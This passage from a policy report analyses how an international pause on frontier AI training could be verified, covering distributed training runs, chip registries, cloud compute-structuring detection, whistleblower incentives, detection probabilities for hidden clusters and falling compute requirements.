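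Memory is the third constraint, and it matters most for small sites. Under DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model and the working data for training, so a site with little memory can train only a small model. Training a small model on more and more data brings diminishing returns, and the same computation would produce a better result in a larger model. Developers can divide one model among several sites, but those sites then have to exchange intermediate results constantly. The company Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way by compressing these results up to a hundredfold.

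### How far distributed runs have come

The most relevant test for a company or state with its own data centers is by Google DeepMind (2026), which reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, around a hundredth of the speed in the two-campus example. Google describes this as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. It says models trained with this method matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks, but 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

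The largest open distributed training run is Covenant-72B, which contributors trained over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The project compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and its chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, with substantially less training data.

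This run is still small compared with frontier training runs. If the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra were GB200 processors running at 30 percent of their 8-bit speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in five months.

| Run | How the chips were arranged | Computation (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Contributors on several continents | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
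| Covenant-72B | Contributors over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Grok 4 | Mainly large data centers | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (rough estimate) | Stargate site in Texas | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4,000 times |
| Epoch AI's 23 sites (never built) | Dedicated fiber | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100,000 times |

Covenant-72B still used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft treaty would allow, and 48 times the amount at which developers would have to report a run in advance. A strict pause would therefore have to deal with open projects from the start.

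If the compute used in decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a run could have passed 10²⁴ FLOP during 2026, and one would pass 10²⁶ FLOP around the start of 2028. Growth may slow before then because these projects depend on other people's chips. At its peak rate, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

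Epoch AI doubts that such projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, but it assumes that the frontier keeps advancing, and a pause would stop that. If the computation used by a project the size of Covenant-72B grew twentyfold a year, it would match the amount used to train Grok 4 in a little over two years. Such projects recruit contributors publicly, so a verifier could easily learn that they exist. Stopping one might be harder. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central operator would have no obvious point for a government to intervene, although no training network was fully decentralized as of mid-2025.

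Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than pre-training, because the computers that attempt tasks can use a version of the model that is a few updates old and so rarely have to wait. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on more than 800 nodes. Attempting the tasks took four times as much computing as updating the model.

Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the distributed method was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Public projects have so far shown that distributed reinforcement learning is technically feasible, but not that it produces better models at the frontier.

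### Whether computing is too widespread to govern

Some people conclude from these developments that governments cannot control AI through computing at all, because the chips are in too many places and software increasingly lets them work together wherever they are. This view has some support. By the estimates used earlier, even Colossus 2 has only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit the reach of regulation if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers.

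The most detailed analysis, by Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that developers could breach rules based only on cluster size, though the cost would rise steeply towards the frontier. The underlying experiments used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, but some of the analysis's conclusions concern models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The analysis also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. At the upper end, that would be more text than anyone has yet collected from the open web. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

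Kryś and colleagues point out that spreading a training run over several sites changes where the chips are, not how many the run needs. They expect computing power to remain important and export controls to remain useful. If anything, a distributed run needs more chips, because drift, compression and limited memory waste some of the computation. A run that loses a third of its computation needs 50% more chips to finish on time. A distributed run also needs more buildings, more electricity contracts and more people to install and repair the machines.

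This reply is convincing for private groups, because a company would have to buy a lot of hardware it had no commercial reason to scatter. Epoch AI sees minimal benefit in spreading a run over a thousand or more very small data centers, "except perhaps for concealing them". Investigators who found such a network could therefore ask for an explanation, unless it belonged to an open volunteer project. The reply is weaker for a state that already owns the chips, controls the power company and can punish staff who talk.

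The main consequence for a verifier is that the size of a hidden training run is limited by the total number of unaccounted-for chips, rather than by the detection limit for a single site. Under a rule like the draft treaty's, the difficulty is finding out which chips work together.

### Remedies

Rahman compares several countermeasures and recommends four. His ratings are judgments, not measurements.

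| Measure | Effect against private groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for staff who report | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration limit for memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry is the most direct remedy because it works regardless of the size of each site. A distributed run also needs more chips than a run at one site, which makes it harder to supply from unregistered stock. But the registry has to include old chips. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google's chips at once, with no loss of quality compared with a version that waited for the slower chips. A registry of only new chips would therefore leave old ones available for untracked training for as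 long as they kept working.

Future chips could enforce the rules themselves through offline licensing or a "fixed set", which would let a chip communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Rahman thinks a fixed set would block distributed training. That seems too optimistic if the restriction applies only to fast links, since DiLoCo is designed to train models without them. Neither mechanism works on most chips in use today.

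#### Counting memory as well as speed

Most proposed rules define a cluster by how fast it computes. Memory matters too, because it determines how large a model each site can train. Chips differ in how much memory they have for a given speed, so two clusters that such a rule treats as identical may be able to train models of quite different sizes.

Rahman suggests adding a memory limit to the draft treaty, so that a group of chips would need registration if it exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). He estimates that this would make the largest model an unregistered group could train about 60 percent smaller, and that a violator would then need roughly five times as many sites to reach the same quality.

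The limit would add little burden, because a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit, and ordinary research workstations have less. It would not stop a determined violator, and the estimate of its effect comes from the same extrapolated model as the rest of Rahman's results. It would help mainly by making a violator use more sites, which requires more purchases and more staff and so gives other verification methods more chances to work.

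#### Sharing information between cloud providers

A developer without its own data centers could rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each job below the reporting limit. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transaction into small sums to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch it:

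1. Each provider verifies who its customers are and records the total operations, speed, duration and data traffic of their jobs.
2. It classifies each job as training, possible training or neither, using limits well below the legal one.
3. It reports the larger jobs to a central body, with an identifier in place of the customer's name.
4. The central body adds up one customer's jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total passes the legal limit, inspectors investigate.

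The providers would not have to read anyone's code or data. Seferis and Fist argue that customers gain little by disguising a training job, because they can add meaningless activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. They accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs. This trade-off is reasonable if, as they expect, fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.

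A strict pause would require many more reports. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a hundredth of the limit. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ratio would mean examining jobs of 10²² FLOP or more. A single server with eight H100s can finish a 10²² FLOP job in about five weeks, so smaller providers would have to take part as well.

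One of their assumptions also fits a pause badly. They consider the method effectively safe if it forces a violator to take three years or more, since the frontier will have moved on by then. The frontier will not move on during a pause, so the central body would have to keep its records and continue adding up each customer's jobs for as long as the pause lasted.

Seferis and Fist say their method fails when training jobs exchange almost no data with each other. When they wrote, the experiments they could cite had used four servers of eight chips each. Covenant-72B and Google's 12-billion-parameter model have since shown that much less communication is enough at a larger scale, so this case now looks more plausible. The method has also not been tested on real cloud records.

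Existing tools are a reasonable starting point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognized cooperative customers' AI training with 95 percent accuracy, using the kind of data that cloud companies already collect. Accuracy falls when a run is divided among providers. The review also describes a simpler proposal, in which each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when they reach a set fraction of the limit.

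Both ideas need providers to pool their records. Companies in one country could start doing so voluntarily or under a national law, but a customer who rented from both American and Chinese companies would escape detection unless the two governments shared reports. Governments have begun to write rules that cover more than a single site. The American export rule of November 2026, for example, counts linked data centers as one.

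#### Reports by staff

A secret training run spread over many sites needs more people than a run at one site, because each site needs staff to receive, install and maintain the hardware. Any of them might report the run. Suppose each person had a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be about 39 percent with 50 people and above 99 percent with 500.

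Real workers don't decide independently whether to report, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole group, and some may not know what the machines are for. Fault-tolerant training could also reduce the number of technicians, because a run can continue while some machines are broken. But a report is still more likely when more people are involved, and a reward program can start at once because it needs no new hardware. Rahman proposes extending the rewards in the Senate's chip-smuggling bill to people who report unauthorized training. He rates this measure's effectiveness against states as low, because one government can hardly reach or protect insiders in another.

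Inspectors can also use reports and financial records to locate sites. Hardware for a large run is expensive even when the buyer splits the order, and money-laundering investigators already know how to connect small transactions. When inspectors find one site, its equipment and records may lead them to the others. Rahman advises visiting all the suspected sites at once, because a fault-tolerant run would survive the loss of one site, and a single visit would warn the operators of the others.

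## Judging how much undetected computing could remain

After months of satellite searches, chip counts and inspections, a verifier will have a list of known sites and an estimate of how many chips are missing, but neither will be certain. The verifier must use them to judge how large a secret project could still exist and what it could achieve before someone found it.

### Three tasks, and which one fails first

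Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be monitored. They divide the verifier's work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. For each task, they ask whether the methods still work as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

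Koopmanschap and Barten expect the checks on monitored chips to work about as well whether a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips or 1,000, because inspectors watch each chip individually. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the site off. Monitoring would cost more if a forbidden run needed fewer chips, because more organizations would own enough of them to break the rule. This conclusion covers only specialized AI chips, and they leave open whether consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could also be used to break the rule.

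Tracking new chips should also remain possible for some years. A secret chip factory would become easier to build if simpler chips were enough to violate the pause. But it would still be larger and easier to find than the data center using its chips, so searches for data centers would fail before searches for factories did.

Verification therefore depends on finding hidden chips. If that fails, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They still don't want researchers to work only on detection, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. Existing proposals tend to neglect detection. Of the eight they compare, six include satellite surveillance, five include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence.

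### How detection weakens with size

The table shows how sites of four sizes would look to a verifier if their owners made no effort to hide them. The power figures assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, following Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power | From above | In electricity records | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | One of a utility's biggest customers | High |
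| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling unusual for so small a building | Similar to bitcoin mines, paper mills and large campuses | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel | Similar to hospitals and cold-storage warehouses | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Similar to millions of US businesses | Very low |

The number of non-AI buildings that resemble AI sites grows quickly as the sites in the table get smaller. At 10 MW, the verifier would have to distinguish AI sites from other data centers and from facilities such as bitcoin mines, 137 of which the US Energy Information Administration has identified, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. At 0.1 MW, the outdoor equipment is of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

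The methods also differ in how much cooperation they require. A state can use its own satellites without asking anyone. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but they need access to the airspace and still show only the outside of a building. Getting electricity records usually requires the utility's help. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be placed near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but are impractical for searching a whole country. Intercepted communications reveal little about training itself, because the chips exchange gradients on an internal network.

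Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They note that the one open study behind this figure, Clymer's satellite classifier, shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

They also caution that some owners may try to hide their data centers. Concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, and they say they have not investigated active concealment enough. A verifier would therefore have to assume that small undeclared clusters exist, treat the middle range as an open question, and expect to find most larger sites. The total stock of untraced chips, on the order of a million, also matters because a developer might link many small sites.

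### What staff reports, interviews and intelligence add

People can report a site that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, partly because both have long precedents and can test almost any claim, from the number of chips in a hall to the purpose of a training run. Scher and colleagues add a motive specific to AI, which is that people who work on a secret project may fear what it could produce.

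Large projects are more exposed to this kind of discovery because every extra worker, supplier and payment adds a witness or a record. A hidden project also needs researchers who know how to train frontier models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to take part, then search financial data for unusual hiring or chip rentals and interview researchers and people close to them. It also proposes anonymous reporting channels, and it would have world leaders publicly declare that joining a secret project is a serious offense even if a superior orders it, which would give reluctant engineers some grounds for refusing.

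It is hard to quantify how well these methods work, because so much depends on how loyal people are and how well they can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that governments could abuse them. A national intelligence agency can work without the other side's consent, but it may lose a source if it reveals how it learned something, so other governments often have to trust its claims without seeing the evidence.

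Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the joint technical body would rely mainly on member states for key intelligence, while the United States and China would also run independent checks. Separate efforts are less likely to miss the same site, but they could also produce accusations that nobody else can confirm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction as a guide to possible methods. That review is better known for criticizing the weak intelligence behind claims about Iraq's weapons. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which would at least let them test their methods before a pause depended on them.

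The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four clear secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and cites an assessed detection probability of about 90 percent for the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a list of discovered programs cannot show how many stayed hidden. The Iraqi effort dates from before 1991, so inspectors found it only after the fact. A nuclear program also usually takes years, which gives investigators time they might not have with a training run.

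### Combining the chances of detection

Several weak methods can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers are estimates of real performance. Suppose that, if a hidden project exists, chip records have a 50 percent chance of exposing it within a year, staff reports 30 percent and satellite images 20 percent. If the three are independent:

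- Chance that all three miss it = 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28
- Chance of detection in one year = 1 − 0.28 = 72 percent
- Chance of detection in two years = 1 − 0.28² = 92 percent

The two-year figure also assumes that a project that escaped detection in the first year is no better hidden than any other. This is often false, because the reasons it escaped may still apply in the second year. For example, it may have bought its chips before record-keeping began and employ only people who will never talk.

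Suppose that one hidden project in five is invisible to all three methods, but each method's average success rate is unchanged. Their success rates against the other four must then be higher, at 62.5, 37.5 and 25 percent. The combined chance of detection falls to 66 percent in the first year and 78 percent after two, and it can never exceed 80 percent, however long the search lasts.

| Years of searching | Detected, independent methods | Detected, with a shared blind spot |
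|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 66% |
| 2 | 92% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% |

The difference is small in the first year, but by the third the chance of missing a project is about 20 percent instead of 2 percent. Adding a second method with the same weakness helps little. For instance, satellite and aircraft images both show only the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend pairing images with electricity data because a site that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of power.

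A verifier also needs to know what a search that finds nothing implies. The answer depends on how likely a hidden project seemed beforehand:

- Remaining chance = prior chance × chance of a miss ÷ (prior chance × chance of a miss + 1 − prior chance)

If the verifier initially saw a 20 percent chance of undetected computing, a year of searching with independent methods and finding nothing would reduce that estimate to about 6.5 percent, and a second such year would reduce it to about 2 percent. With the shared blind spot, the estimate would still be about 5 percent after two years, and further searching would hardly lower it. The calculation ignores false alarms. Two governments could also start with very different estimates and so disagree after seeing the same evidence.

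A blind test of all the methods could replace some of these guesses, because it would show which methods missed the same sites. It would be especially useful for sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, where there is the least published evidence.

### How better algorithms shrink the margin

A detection limit that is adequate at the start of a pause may later become inadequate, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a task that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 after two years, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes doubtful. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, the same decline takes more than five years.

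Published estimates of how quickly AI is becoming more efficient vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. It also cites a study of the cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that cost fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold for improvements in efficiency.

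| Basis of the estimate | Fall per year | Time for 100,000 chips to become 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow case, for illustration | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| Small training runs of constant size | 1.9-fold | 3.4 years |
| 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 2.2 years |
| Cost of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.9 years |
| Top of the Safety Report's range | 6-fold | 1.2 years |
| Catching up with known capabilities | 60-fold | 6 months |

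The last figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far. The estimate relies partly on subjective weights and is far higher than most others, but it is still relevant because a hidden project might well try to reproduce an existing capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that are more typical, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei.

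Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* concludes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar spread. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, estimated capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4.

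All these rates come from years when training runs grew quickly, and a pause would change that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the growth may explain most of the measured gains, because some improvements save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months, instead of every eight, if the size of the run stays fixed. Nearly all of the gain at a fixed size came from the switch to transformer models. The 13-month estimate is for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the cap in the draft treaty, so it is only a loose guide to frontier training.

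Efficiency would keep rising for other reasons. Researchers could keep testing ideas in permitted small runs. They could also use existing models to help with that research and to prepare better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most past gains. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore prohibits some AI research as well as large runs, though a ban on research is much harder to verify. A pause would probably slow the decline in computing needs, but nobody has measured by how much. A cautious verifier should assume that these needs will fall by a factor of three each year until there is evidence of a slower decline.

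Improvements in training methods would have a large effect on a long pause. Under the earlier 16-bit assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year and the hidden project had access to the improvements, it could reach the same capability in under three years by starting its run in the second year with better methods. If the requirement fell 1.5-fold a year, the project would need a little over five years.

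Unlike faster chips, which help only if they reach the hidden site, better algorithms also work on old chips.

### Whether a hidden project could matter before it was found

A secret cluster threatens the pause only if it can do something important before others discover it and respond. The table compares the illustrative detection chances from above with the length of a training run. It assumes that detection is equally likely at any time of year and that algorithms do not improve.

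| Hidden H100s | Run (FLOP) | Time needed | Chance of finishing unfound, independent methods | With a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 90% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 9.5 months | 36% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | 36% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 8 years | below 0.01% | 20% |

Detection methods that take a year to work are nearly useless against a run that takes a month. They work much better against slow runs, provided the project isn't in the blind spot. The real chance of detecting the smaller cluster would be lower than for the larger one, so the rows for the smaller cluster overstate the verifier's chances.

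The AI Futures Project estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be about 33,000 to 460,000 H100-equivalents, based on the rough world total of 33 million estimated earlier. The upper figure is well above the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out for a single site, though diverted chips could be spread across several sites.

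A project with 460,000 H100-equivalents could complete a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. But *Introducing Plan A*, an account of the proposal on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a state hiding 1.5 percent of computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

The longer estimate depends on how much research slows when computing is scarce. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with 1 percent of the computing would be 36 times slower, so progress that took the whole frontier six months would take it 18 years. At the low end of the interval, it would take about six years. The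 group says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving, which also determines how quickly the detection margin shrinks. It also wants better limits on what a secret project could gain from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Whether a hidden project is large enough to matter depends on the purpose of the pause. If governments fear that a rival will overtake them, a project with 1 percent of the world's computing may be tolerable for several years. If they believe that one model above the cap could cause a catastrophe, the verifier has to find the project's chips before training begins.

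### How much doubt governments can accept

No calculation can settle what level of risk is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. According to an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The negotiations failed to produce a complete ban.

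A made-up example shows why the choice between three and seven inspections was political. Suppose 70 tremors a year were suspicious and one of them was a test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 4 percent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 10 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but even seven visits could have missed the test. More visits would also have given the Americans more opportunities to see other things on Soviet territory.

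The essay argues that AI worsens this tradeoff between assurance and secrecy. Restricting inspectors' access protects secrets but leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further checks. Better AI analysis doesn't resolve the conflict, because the same software that detects a forbidden run can also infer secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and learn more from them later with a stronger system.

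The essay proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the inspected side should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. Whether this can work against a hostile state is, in the essay's own words, conjecture. Its main example is an agreement to declare and monitor large runs, not a pause. The argument applies most strongly when chips keep running and inspectors want to know what they compute, and much less to a pause that switches the chips off.

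A government could give more assurance about hidden sites by revealing all its chip purchases and clusters, without showing anyone its code. This would also address the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

The parties would also have to decide in advance how much evidence they need before acting and how they would respond. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze the response to a violation, but it affects how much doubt the parties can tolerate. If a government needs six months to confirm a suspicion and persuade its allies, a method that gives three months' warning is too slow. A state that could resume its own training quickly might accept more doubt, though that ability would make others more suspicious.

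A government might estimate a 5 percent chance that a rival has hidden enough chips to break the cap. Whether that risk is too high depends on what would happen without a pause, when the rival could use all its chips openly.
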